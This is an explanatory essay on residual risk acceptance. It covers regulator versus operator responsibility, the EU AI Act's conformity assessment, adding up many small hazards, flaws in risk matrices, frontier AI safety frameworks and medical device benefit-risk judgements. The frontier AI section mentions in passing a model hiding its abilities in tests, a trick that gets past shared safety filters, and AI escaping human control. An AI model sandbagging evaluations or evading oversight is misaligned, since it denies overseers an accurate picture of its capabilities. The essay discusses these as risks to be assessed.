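The last column barely changes from row to row. The company remains responsible for its decision to expose people to a risk after a regulator approves it, although people often assume that the regulator takes the risk over. The regulator decides a different question, which is whether the company has made an adequate case.

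ONR's nuclear guidance quotes an international guide: "The licensee retains primary responsibility for safety". One licence condition requires qualified people appointed by the licensee to control any work that may affect safety. ONR says this condition is meant to keep the licensee responsible for what happens on its site each day.

Independent checking also leaves responsibility with the operator or owner. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, guidance on an earlier version of the offshore rules, explains that the independent specialist has no duties under those rules. The operator or owner must run an effective checking scheme, so it can't blame the specialist for a bad one. Similarly, under American law, a car manufacturer that meets a federal standard can still be liable in the ordinary courts.

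Rushton and Finch argue in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (2018) that the duty to convince the regulator adds little to a chemical company's existing duties. A comparable site outside the major-hazard rules must also reduce its risks to ALARP, but only the major-hazard site has to share its reasoning. If the major-hazard site later explodes, a letter from the regulator may be useful evidence, but the burden of proof stays with the company.

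This division makes practical sense. A regulator might examine a relief valve and its maintenance plan and find both adequate. If the company stops maintaining the valve two years later, only the company can notice straight away. It would have less reason to check if the approval had shifted responsibility for the valve to the regulator.

High-risk medical devices in the US are an exception, because the FDA's full approval shifts some of the cost of residual risk to the patient. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this approval blocks many injury claims under state law. The manufacturer still has duties to the FDA, but an injured patient may be unable to sue over a design that the FDA approved.

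### Why let companies decide?

The people who built a system usually know it best. America's aviation regulator, the FAA, has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers carry out much of its certification work. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all of this work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. A regulator that lacks the builders' knowledge might still approve the residual risk, but its approval would add little assurance.

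Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a developer of new technology writing a safety case can choose the methods that suit its system. This draws on the developer's expertise and avoids rules that soon go out of date.

A second argument is about ownership. If managers come to see the regulator's approval as the goal, they may produce documents for the regulator and run the plant some other way. Rushton and Finch describe a safety report that went only to the company's safety manager and the control room, and ask how the company's leadership could have known about it and supported it. The danger is real, but it is a reason to make directors read the report, and a regulator could require that.

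Approval also takes time, and people can die during the delay. If a new pump would prevent ten deaths a year, a six-month review delays it long enough for five people to die, so the review is worthwhile only if it prevents more than five deaths. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wanted simpler safety cases and earlier discussions between companies and regulators.

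However, safety review can be wrongly blamed for delays. ONR could not license Sizewell C in 2022, and the company waited about two more years for a licence. The two outstanding problems were a shareholders' agreement and the ownership of land.

### Why bring in an outsider?

A company that accepts a risk usually keeps the profit, while other people may suffer most of the harm. Lawsuits and fines are supposed to correct this, but a company can't pay more than it has.

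Suppose a firm worth £50 million runs a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do £2 billion of harm. A safeguard costing £200,000 a year would halve that chance.

Expected harm avoided: £2 billion × 1/2,000 = £1 million a year

Expected loss avoided by the owners: £50 million × 1/2,000 = £25,000 a year

The safeguard would bring society benefits worth five times its cost, but the owners' share would be worth only an eighth of its cost. Honest owners may buy it anyway, and compulsory insurance would give them more reason to. But the threat of punishment after an accident can't make the safeguard worth as much to the owners as it is to society, because bankruptcy limits the punishment too.

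People who live next to the plant may get little from it. They never agreed to the risk and cannot inspect the relief valves. They have no equivalent of the American military's user representative to speak for them inside the company, but Rushton and Finch describe the regulator as raising questions on the public's behalf.

Public legitimacy would be a reason to require a regulator's approval even if companies were unbiased. Choosing a disproportion factor of 3 or 10 is partly a judgement about how much other people's safety is worth, and good engineering does not entitle a company to make that judgement for a town. A regulator gets its legal authority from a legislature and answers to elected politicians, so the town has some means of objecting. This argument is weaker when the regulator keeps its reasons secret.

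### Evidence from aircraft, factories and oil platforms

The arguments about knowledge and conflict of interest both apply to delegated aircraft certification, because the manufacturer's employees have the knowledge but also depend on the manufacturer for their pay. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a House of Representatives committee investigated this delegation. Its 2020 report cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did certification work perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

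Congress tightened the rules that year. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and the order of furloughs. This is the same problem as Pike's bonus, on a larger scale.

US passenger airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash while the FAA delegated heavily. That record makes it hard to argue that delegation always fails, but it can't show that delegation is safe, because crews, maintenance and air traffic control deserve much of the credit. The survey and the panel's findings support protecting the employees more than they support abolishing delegation.

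The clearest evidence about conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Economists led by Esther Duflo found that these auditors reported 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. In a two-year experiment, the economists randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

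All the auditors in the Gujarat experiment were nominally independent, but their behaviour depended on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. The finding may not fully apply to safety regulation in Europe, because pollution is easier to measure than the chance of an explosion and enforcement may differ between the two places.

There is less evidence on safety-case regimes. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but critics warn that a safety case can give false assurance because it is hard to write or review well.

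No platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters in the roughly 31 years since operators began to need accepted safety cases. But Piper Alpha was the only one in the roughly 21 years of production up to then. If the rate had stayed at one in 21 years, the chance of none in the next 31 would be *e*^(−31/21), or about 23%. The record is encouraging, but it would not be very surprising even if safety cases had achieved nothing.

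Recalls can be slow. Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2015 and recalled it over its driver warnings in December 2023, after many crashes. Regulators who rely on recalls learn from accidents, so recalls suit products whose failures are fairly small, easy to see and possible to fix before many more occur. At a nuclear site, the first accident might be the one the regulator needed to prevent, so the case for prior approval is much stronger there, even without good data on how many accidents approval prevents.

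### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets providers assess many high-risk systems themselves and requires outside assessment for others. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit and policing, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as some medical devices.

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The wording, "is judged to be acceptable", does not specify who judges. But providers must comply with the rule, so the judgement is theirs in the first instance. They also choose, and must define in advance, the measures and thresholds for their tests.

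Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* compares this test with ALARP and points out that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. The comparison is useful but inexact, because Article 9 calls for design to reduce risk as far as "technically feasible" and does not mention gross disproportion or cost. It also covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Read literally, the article excludes a severe risk that nobody knows how to reduce, whereas HSE's tolerability test could rule out the activity that creates it.

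Before selling a system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who performs the assessment.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as some face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied recognised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
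| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Self-assessment requires the provider to check its quality management, technical documentation and design process, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. But nobody outside the company has to agree with the result before the system goes on sale.

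For biometrics, the choice depends on standards that mostly don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports one published standard, on quality management. Unless the others or official substitutes are ready in time, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body.

The dates in the table are new. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made it law, taking effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first rules were due to begin. The regulation gives late standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons for the delay. It also moves machinery out of the Act's main system and into separate machinery law, where matching requirements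 are due by August 2028.

A provider that lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A private company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and leaves its design alone might never have to make an Article 9 judgement about it. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption for many systems, but the rule gives companies a reason to launch early and put off major changes.

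For most of the listed uses, regulation will resemble the American regime for cars. The provider certifies its own system, and authorities can later investigate, impose fines and order a recall. Recalls depend on someone noticing the harm, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software unfairly marked them down, so authorities will have to look for such failures. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

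Notified bodies raise the same problem as Gujarat's auditors. A biometric provider that needs an assessment from a notified body can normally choose the body, though a public authority does the assessment if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities. The 2026 amendments create another exception for some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs outside assessment, the EU's AI Office is responsible for it. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body performs badly, but the provider still pays the body directly.

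## Can many accepted hazards make an unacceptable system?

Whether a manager or a regulator has the last word, most of these decisions concern one hazard at a time. Suppose a machine has 300 independent hazards in its log, and each has a chance of just under 1 in a million a year of causing a fatal accident. The chance of at least one fatal accident is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 300/1,000,000, or 3 in 10,000 a year

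With 1,000 of these machines in use, there will be about 0.3 fatal accidents a year, or one every three years or so.

On the American grid, each hazard is "catastrophic" and "improbable", so its risk is "medium" and the programme manager may accept it. The manager could accept 300 such hazards without anyone more senior seeing the total. If the log instead had one entry, "the machine kills someone", its probability would be "remote" and its risk "serious", so the programme executive officer would have to accept it.

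HSE's guideline limits raise the same concern. For someone who lives beside one of the machines and would die in any of these accidents, each hazard carries a risk of under 1 in a million a year, which is broadly acceptable. Together, the hazards carry three times the 1 in 10,000 a year at which a risk to the public becomes unacceptable.

### Starting from the total

Civil aviation avoids this problem by setting the total acceptable risk first and then dividing it up. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft manufacturers, traces the method to the British regulator's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. It concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should happen no more than once in 10 million flight hours.

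Checking every hazard against that total turned out to be impractical. The regulator instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic "failure conditions", such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and still uses the figure. The weak part of the derivation is the assumption of 100 conditions. An older European guide, *AMJ 25.1309*, describes that number as arbitrary, because nobody can check the total until they have analysed all of an aircraft's systems together. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each at its limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA also counts a calculated figure of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 1 in a billion, so even 100 conditions could exceed the total. Many conditions are probably far below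 their limits, which would help offset this.

For aircraft makers, meeting the number alone also isn't enough. Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and makers can't rely on a low calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA says its figures are not targets for the accident rate, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. That record is better evidence for the whole set of rules than for the guess of 100.

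The method still has an advantage over the 300-entry log because it requires somebody to choose the total. If the machine's owner had set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, each hazard's equal share would have been 1 in 30 million. A manager who accepted a hazard at 1 in a million would have used 30 shares.

### Where addition misleads

If every estimate in a hazard log is right and no accident is counted twice, their sum gives the correct expected number of accidents, even when the hazards are linked. Links only change how the accidents are spread over time, so a power cut might cause five accidents on one day, followed by years with none. But links between parts of a system often make the individual estimates wrong.

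Suppose an accident requires two sensors to fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing that year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in a million. But if 1% of each sensor's failures come from a shared power supply, the chance that the supply disables both is 1 in 100,000, ten times as high. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to check for independence by examining equipment installed close together, outside events such as a bird strike or burst tyre, and errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several parts.

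A mitigation that appears in many entries causes a similar problem. Suppose 100 of the machine's 300 hazards depend on the same alarm, and each entry assumes that the alarm fails 1% of the time. If it really fails 5% of the time, the risk from each of those hazards rises from 1 to 5 in a million. Someone reviewing a single entry might not be very concerned, but that one error raises the machine's total risk from 3 to 7 in 10,000.

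The FAA has a method for part of this problem, which applies when several dangerous combinations of failures include the same hidden failure. The manufacturer assumes the hidden failure has already happened, then adds up the probabilities of the other failures that would then cause a catastrophe. In the FAA's worked example, one of these other failures is just within the limit by itself, but their combined probability exceeds it.

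Addition can also overstate the risk. If an infusion pump's log has one entry for a stuck decimal key and another for "the pump delivers ten times the dose", both may include the same overdoses. Adding up accidents instead of hazards, and counting each accident once, avoids this. It is easier to do if the log links hazards to accidents, as the British procedure recommends. Cautious estimates can also inflate the total. It may be sensible for an engineer who is unsure to double a figure, but if 300 engineers do so, the total will be twice what any of them believes it to be.

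Splitting a hazard doesn't change the total risk, but it can change who sees it. A catastrophic accident with a probability of 5 in a million is "remote" and a serious risk. If a team splits it into ten entries, one for each cause, and each has a probability of 0.5 in a million, each entry is only a medium risk. The team may have good reasons to do this, since different causes need different mitigations. An easy safeguard is to rate the accident as a whole before deciding who may accept the risk.

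Adding up the risks in a hazard log, by any method, leaves out the hazards that nobody has thought of. The total is therefore too low by an unknown amount, unless cautious estimates for the logged hazards happen to make up the difference.

### The trouble with risk matrices

Most hazard logs contain ratings such as "medium", which can't be added. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) quotes the international standard on risk assessment techniques, which lists as a limitation of matrices that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one.

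The Osprey's 12 unresolved risks rated catastrophic and "remote" are a real example. The American standard's suggested range for "remote" is 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. If the Navy used that range per flight hour, the 12 risks together came to between 12 and 12,000 catastrophic accidents per million flight hours. The upper figure is absurd, because it would mean about 10,000 such accidents in the hours the fleet has flown. Even the lower figure means one accident every 83,000 hours. The 16 risks rated "improbable" could have added almost nothing to the lower figure or more than doubled it.

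The best-known criticism of matrices is that they can also put risks in the wrong order. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%. Cox also proved that a matrix can do worse than guessing when severe accidents tend to be rare and mild ones common.

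The proof uses a matrix with two rows and two columns. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it. A hazard that is low on both scales is a low risk, and one that is high on just one scale is a medium risk. The true risk is frequency times severity. Now suppose that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75:

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | True risk |
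|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.14 |

Hazard B has four times the risk of hazard A but a lower rating. Any hazard on this line with a medium rating has a true risk below 0.125, and any with a low rating has a true risk above 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every such pair in the wrong order, which makes it less accurate than tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

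Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, describes this pattern of frequency and severity as quite common, and Vatanpour and colleagues expect it wherever safety work has made the worst accidents rare. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from an earlier edition of the American military standard ranks two leaks in the reverse order of their risk.

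The proof doesn't show how often real matrices rank risks in the wrong order. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix nevertheless ranked the real infections correctly, though its "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers got a wrong order only after adding four invented data points, taken from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated "medium" although their risks were well below that of a virus rated "low".

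They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them, and that nobody should abandon them entirely. This is a fair reading of a small test, but the test was also easy because blood services had already reduced the worst risks, leaving few higher-rated infections for the matrix to misplace. The researchers also assigned the severity scores using their own judgement.

The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices on more practical grounds. He lists Cox's objections but still finds matrices very effective for getting timely results from a workshop, though he warns that biased users can produce misleading ratings. Cox also offers a minimum test called weak consistency, which requires everything in a matrix's top category to be riskier than everything in its bottom one. A top cell therefore can't share an edge with a bottom cell, because hazards just either side of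 that edge would have almost the same risk. Both the American and British military grids pass this part of the test.

A matrix that passes can probably separate the worst hazards from the trivial ones, which is enough to decide what to discuss first. The middle categories are much less reliable, even though on the American grid the line between "medium" and "serious" determines who signs off on the risk.

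### Looking at the whole system

British defence projects have to consider the total as well as each risk. The UK Ministry of Defence requires them to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable "individually and in total" before anyone accepts them. (Makers of medical devices have a similar duty to judge a device's overall residual risk, which they weigh against its benefit.)

An ALARP decision can change when hazards are assessed in total rather than one at a time. Suppose a £300,000 upgrade to all 1,000 machines would halve the risk from each of 100 hazards, and each accident kills one person. Over 20 years, halving the risk from one hazard prevents 0.01 expected deaths, which is worth £22,640 at HSE's figure. The upgrade costs 13 times that, so the owner could refuse it even with a disproportion factor of 10. An owner who repeated this calculation for each hazard would refuse the upgrade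 100 times. But across all 100 hazards, the upgrade prevents one expected death, worth £2,264,000, which is more than seven times its cost.

Under Ministry of Defence rules, operating duty holders in military aviation should hold and regularly review an aggregate view of the risk for each type of aircraft and for all the aircraft they are responsible for. However, the ministry describes this view as a compilation of risk registers, and its matrix rates only single risks. A duty holder who reads 300 entries together may well notice that 100 of them mention the same alarm, but won't be able to tell from them whether the total risk is 3 or 30 in 10,000.

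To put a number on the total risk, a team has to estimate the probability of each accident and add up the results. Engineers often use a fault tree for this, a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Fault trees handle shared causes well if the engineers know about those causes, but they also need a failure rate for every part, and nobody has these rates for most software or human errors. The UK Ministry of Defence also tells safety committees to resist "ever more complex calculations" that aren't worth the time and cost.

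One good reason to calculate a total anyway is that accident records can test it. Across the 1,000 machines, each of the 300 hazards should cause an accident about once in 1,000 years, so almost no record could prove a single estimate wrong. Together, the hazards should cause 0.3 accidents a year. If three happened in the first year, the total would almost certainly be too low, because the chance of three or more at that rate is about 0.4%. Some of the individual estimates would then have to be wrong, though nobody would know which ones.

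### Separate thresholds for frontier AI

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly assess dangers one domain at a time. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A company might have one threshold for helping to make biological weapons, another for cyberattacks and a third for automating AI research.

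In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers' frameworks tend to accept risks individually, and that any method for combining them is often missing or only implied. They also point out that a capability threshold is only a proxy for an estimate of likelihood and harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for estimates of risk, but a developer can give these as ratings on a matrix, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", and these ratings again cannot be added together.

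As with the machine, modest risks could add up. If, for illustration, a model had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe in each of five independent domains, its total risk would be about 4.9% a year. A real model's risks are probably not independent. The same filters may block dangerous requests about both viruses and hacking, so a trick that gets past them could work for both. Someone who stole the model could remove its safeguards in every domain. A model that could hide its abilities in one test might hide them in others.

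Risk can also accumulate from one release to the next. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers judge "marginal risk", the change in risk relative to a baseline, which may be the company's previous model or a competitor's. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 10% over the previous one, every increase might look acceptable, but the final model would be 2.6 times as risky as the model that preceded all ten.

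### Would a total mean anything?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects disaster if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods, has published a more severe criticism. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined frameworks that five leading developers issued between December 2023 and March 2025. They found that the companies listed dangers they could foresee but never estimated the total risk, which includes risk from dangers they had missed. None of the frameworks included an acceptable level of residual risk or a process for producing probabilities. The researchers ask companies to publish and explain numbers for the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and the residual risk they are willing to accept.

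One objection is that such numbers would be spurious. Aviation's total started from accident records, but nobody has data on how often an AI system escapes human control. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. They also doubt that harms as different as cyberattacks, discrimination and loss of trust can be measured on one scale. A company that had to publish a total would be tempted to publish a low one, and it might reassure readers more than it should.

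Collman and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that people would dispute the numbers, and consider that largely the reason to publish them. Even a guess shows others what the company believes, and the company can improve it as evidence comes in. They also predict that an honest total would be too high to justify carrying on. Readers who don't share that prediction can still accept the argument for publishing.

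The reply is a good reason not to publish "2.3%", but a weaker reason not to publish a wide range. Suppose a company thinks the yearly risk in each of five domains is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The total is then between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20. That range is too wide for deciding whether to release the model, but it shows that the company can't rule out a risk most people would find alarming.

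Harms that can't be measured on one scale can be kept separate. For example, a company could add up expected deaths and report discrimination alongside them. This would stop it from using an improvement in one to excuse a severe risk in the other. Some established industries do allow a version of this offsetting under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets a larger reduction elsewhere make up for a risk. Offsetting makes more sense when the risks are of the same kind and fall on the same people.

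Even without probabilities, a developer can list the safeguards that each risk domain relies on, as an engineer would with a machine's alarm. If one filter appears under biology, cyberattacks and fraud, the person approving the release can see that a way round it would raise all three risks, even if nobody knows by how much.

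## How is a medical device's overall risk weighed against its benefit?

Makers of medical devices also have to judge a total risk that they can't calculate, and they weigh it against the device's benefit to patients. They follow ISO 14971, whose order of preference for safety measures came up earlier. The third edition, ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), is the latest, and ISO reviewed and confirmed it in 2025. The companion guidance, ISO/TR 24971 (2020), has an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023). Work on a replacement for the guidance began in July 2026, according to Germany's standards body, DIN.

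### From single risks to the whole device

A manufacturer starts by deciding which risks it will accept. The standard requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable levels itself. Top management writes a policy, and the project team uses it to set criteria for the particular device, which go into the risk management plan. Writing the criteria down at the start makes them harder to change once the results are in.

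The team then compares each residual risk with the criteria. If a risk does not meet them, the team looks for further mitigations. It may weigh that risk against the device's medical benefit only when no further mitigation is practicable.

Suppose the plan for the invented infusion pump allows one tenfold overdose in every 10 million infusions. In the earlier example, four a year still get through in basic mode, which exceeds that limit. Removing basic mode would prevent them but would also deny patients any drug the library doesn't list. The company can keep basic mode if its clinical experts judge that access to those drugs is worth four tenfold overdoses a year. It can't count the sales it would lose by removing the mode, because the ISO guidance excludes business and economic advantages from the comparison. If the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, van Vroonhoven writes, the company must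 change the device or restrict its use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients, and must abandon the device if neither works.

Whether a device's benefit outweighs its risk also depends on what other treatments exist. Bills (2021), in *ISO 14971:2019*, describes an early mechanical heart with a death rate of 40%. Without it, 70% of patients died, so the FDA cleared it. Less than a year later, a competitor released one with a death rate of 30%, and the first maker had to withdraw its product, although it was no more dangerous than before.

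After accepting each individual risk, the manufacturer judges the device's overall residual risk. Under the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, it first compared the overall risk with its criteria and could consider the benefit if the device did not meet them. The 2019 edition replaced these two steps with one judgement that always includes the benefit. A device with 300 small risks, all within their limits, can therefore still be judged unacceptable if it helps patients little.

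The EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), is stricter about individual risks than the standard. It requires manufacturers to minimise all known and foreseeable risks and weigh them against the benefit, while the standard requires this weighing only for individual risks that fail the manufacturer's own criteria.

### Reaching a judgement without a formula

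The ISO guidance rejects adding up the individual risks, because they involve different harms and some of their probabilities come from good data while others are guesses. It suggests several other methods but doesn't recommend one over the rest.

A team can plot every residual risk on a matrix and look for clusters near the limit. This is quick, but it has all the weaknesses of risk matrices. The team can also compare the device, risk by risk, with similar ones on the market. That comparison can use real injury reports, but it can't show that the existing devices are safe enough, and there is little to compare a truly new device with.

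The guidance is more helpful on mitigations that interfere with each other. One instruction might tell staff never to leave an unconscious patient unattended, while another tells them to stand behind a screen during an X-ray. Both are sensible, but staff can't follow both when they X-ray an unconscious patient. Having too many warnings can also make each one less effective. The guidance calls for extra care where designers have allowed more risk to one person in order to protect another, as can happen with a nurse and a patient.

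Under the standard, people with the necessary knowledge, experience and authority weigh a device's overall risk against its benefit. The guidance describes the role of clinical experts as essential and calls for any experts the manufacturer brings in to have some independence from the designers. Bills, who has served on the standard's working group for over 20 years, would also include an expert in product liability insurance and risk specialists from outside the project. Patients need not take part, though the guidance suggests focus groups as one way to hear from them.

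Weighing a device's overall risk against its benefit produces a written argument. Bills thinks a single number is impossible because benefit has several independent parts, such as less pain and better mobility. Readers can dispute the argument but can't recalculate it, so it matters a great deal who makes it.

The manufacturer must then tell users about significant residual risks in the documents that come with the device. This helps the user, and sometimes the patient, decide whether the device is worth using in a particular case, but it doesn't reduce the risk. The manufacturer decides which risks are significant. The EU regulation is broader and requires manufacturers to disclose "any residual risks", but a long list can hide the important ones. The user is often a nurse or doctor, so patients may learn of a risk only if staff tell them.

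### Cost under European law

European device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", rather than "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to LRQA, manufacturers could not use ALARP to bring in economic considerations under the older directives. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group objected that a strict reading gave manufacturers no clear point at which to stop reducing risk, and might keep safe and affordable devices from patients.

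The EU regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer can therefore leave out an extra alarm that would confuse nurses, but it can't leave one out merely because it is expensive.

Cost can still matter indirectly. Suppose a device prevents 100 deaths a year and causes two. A new part would halve the deaths it causes, but would raise the price so much that hospitals treated 5% fewer patients. The device would then prevent 95 deaths and cause about one, so adding the part would lead to about four more deaths a year. Under the ISO guidance, cost counts to the extent that it affects people's health, so this would be a valid reason to leave the part out. It is less clear that it would be valid under the EU wording, because the part improves the benefit-risk ratio for each patient treated.

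If the manufacturer paid for the part out of its profits, hospitals would treat as many patients as before, and the argument for leaving the part out would no longer apply. The main practical difference between the two tests is that under ALARP, the manufacturer could still refuse the part if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

### What the FDA weighs

American law requires the FDA itself to weigh the probable benefit to health of the riskiest devices against their probable risk of injury or illness before they can be sold. The FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains how it does this, and also covers new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

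Reviewers consider how large the benefit is, how likely a patient is to get it and how long it lasts, then do the same for the harms. They also consider how uncertain the evidence is, what alternatives exist and how patients view the trade-off. Neither the FDA nor the ISO standard gives these factors fixed weights.

The FDA once reviewed an implanted heart monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital. Implanting it took two days in hospital, and similar monitors that needed no implant worked about as well. The FDA decided that a net saving of one day did not justify the risk of surgery and found the device not approvable.

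The FDA gives patients' preferences more weight than the ISO standard does. The agency considers a risk unreasonable only if no set of reasonable patients would accept it for the probable benefit. A device that most patients would refuse could therefore be available to the few who want it. This rule makes sense because everyone else can decline the device.

### A tool that reads scans

Diagnostic devices are harder to judge because their errors harm people in different ways. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a blood test for women whose mammograms look suspicious. In a study of 400 such women, the test would spare 225 an unnecessary immediate biopsy but miss three cancers, or 75 biopsies avoided for each cancer missed. The FDA points out that a biopsy and a missed cancer count equally in this ratio. The agency might well refuse the test, though it would probably consult an advisory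 panel first.

The same problem arises for an AI tool that reads scans. Suppose radiologists screen 10,000 women, find 50 cancers and recall 300 women who turn out to be healthy. With the tool, they find 60 cancers and recall 500 healthy women, which is 10 more cancers found and 200 more false alarms.

Let *w* be the number of false alarms that would be as bad as finding one cancer early is good. The net benefit, measured in false alarms, is:

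10*w* − 200

The tool is worthwhile if *w* is more than 20, but testing cannot determine what *w* should be. A woman whose mother died of breast cancer might set it at 500, while someone who has been through a painful biopsy and weeks of worry might set it at 15.

The figure for extra cancers can also overstate the benefit, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Suppose four of the 10 are like this, and that treating a woman unnecessarily is as bad as 10 false alarms. The benefit falls to 6*w* and the harm rises to 240, so *w* now has to be more than 40.

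| Value of finding one harmful cancer, in false alarms | Net benefit if all 10 cancers are harmful | Net benefit if four are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −100 | −180 |
| 30 | +100 | −60 |
| 50 | +300 | +60 |

In the middle row, a manufacturer that counts every extra cancer as a benefit would approve a tool that does more harm than good.

So far, the sum treats the women as one group. Before her scan, each woman has a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tool finds a cancer the radiologists would have missed, and a 1 in 50 chance of an extra false alarm. If every woman has the same chances, each can decide whether the possible benefit is worth the risk.

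But suppose 2,000 of the women are under 50, and the tool works badly for them. It finds none of the extra cancers in this group but causes 120 of the extra false alarms. Here are the results if *w* is 30 and all the extra cancers are harmful:

| Group | Extra cancers found | Extra false alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 women aged 50 or over | 10 | 80 | +220 |
| 2,000 women under 50 | 0 | 120 | −120 |
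| All 10,000 | 10 | 200 | +100 |

The tool passes overall, but the younger women get only harm from it, whatever the value of *w*. Limiting the tool to women of 50 and over would more than double its net benefit. The FDA can limit a device's approval to the patients it helps, but only if the study's results show who they are.

### One approval, and the evidence behind the rest

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, AI software that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It determines whether the patient should be referred to a specialist, and no doctor has to interpret the image. In its trial, the software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild damage and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 others.

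A false alarm meant an unnecessary visit to a specialist, a fairly small harm. The 25 missed patients are more worrying, but how much they count against the software depends on what would have happened without it. The FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. A miss leaves someone who would not have been examined anyway little worse off, unless the false reassurance stops them from seeking an examination. But it could delay treatment by a year for someone who would otherwise have seen a specialist. The approval therefore looks sound for clinics whose patients rarely get eye examinations, and weaker for clinics that already examine everyone.

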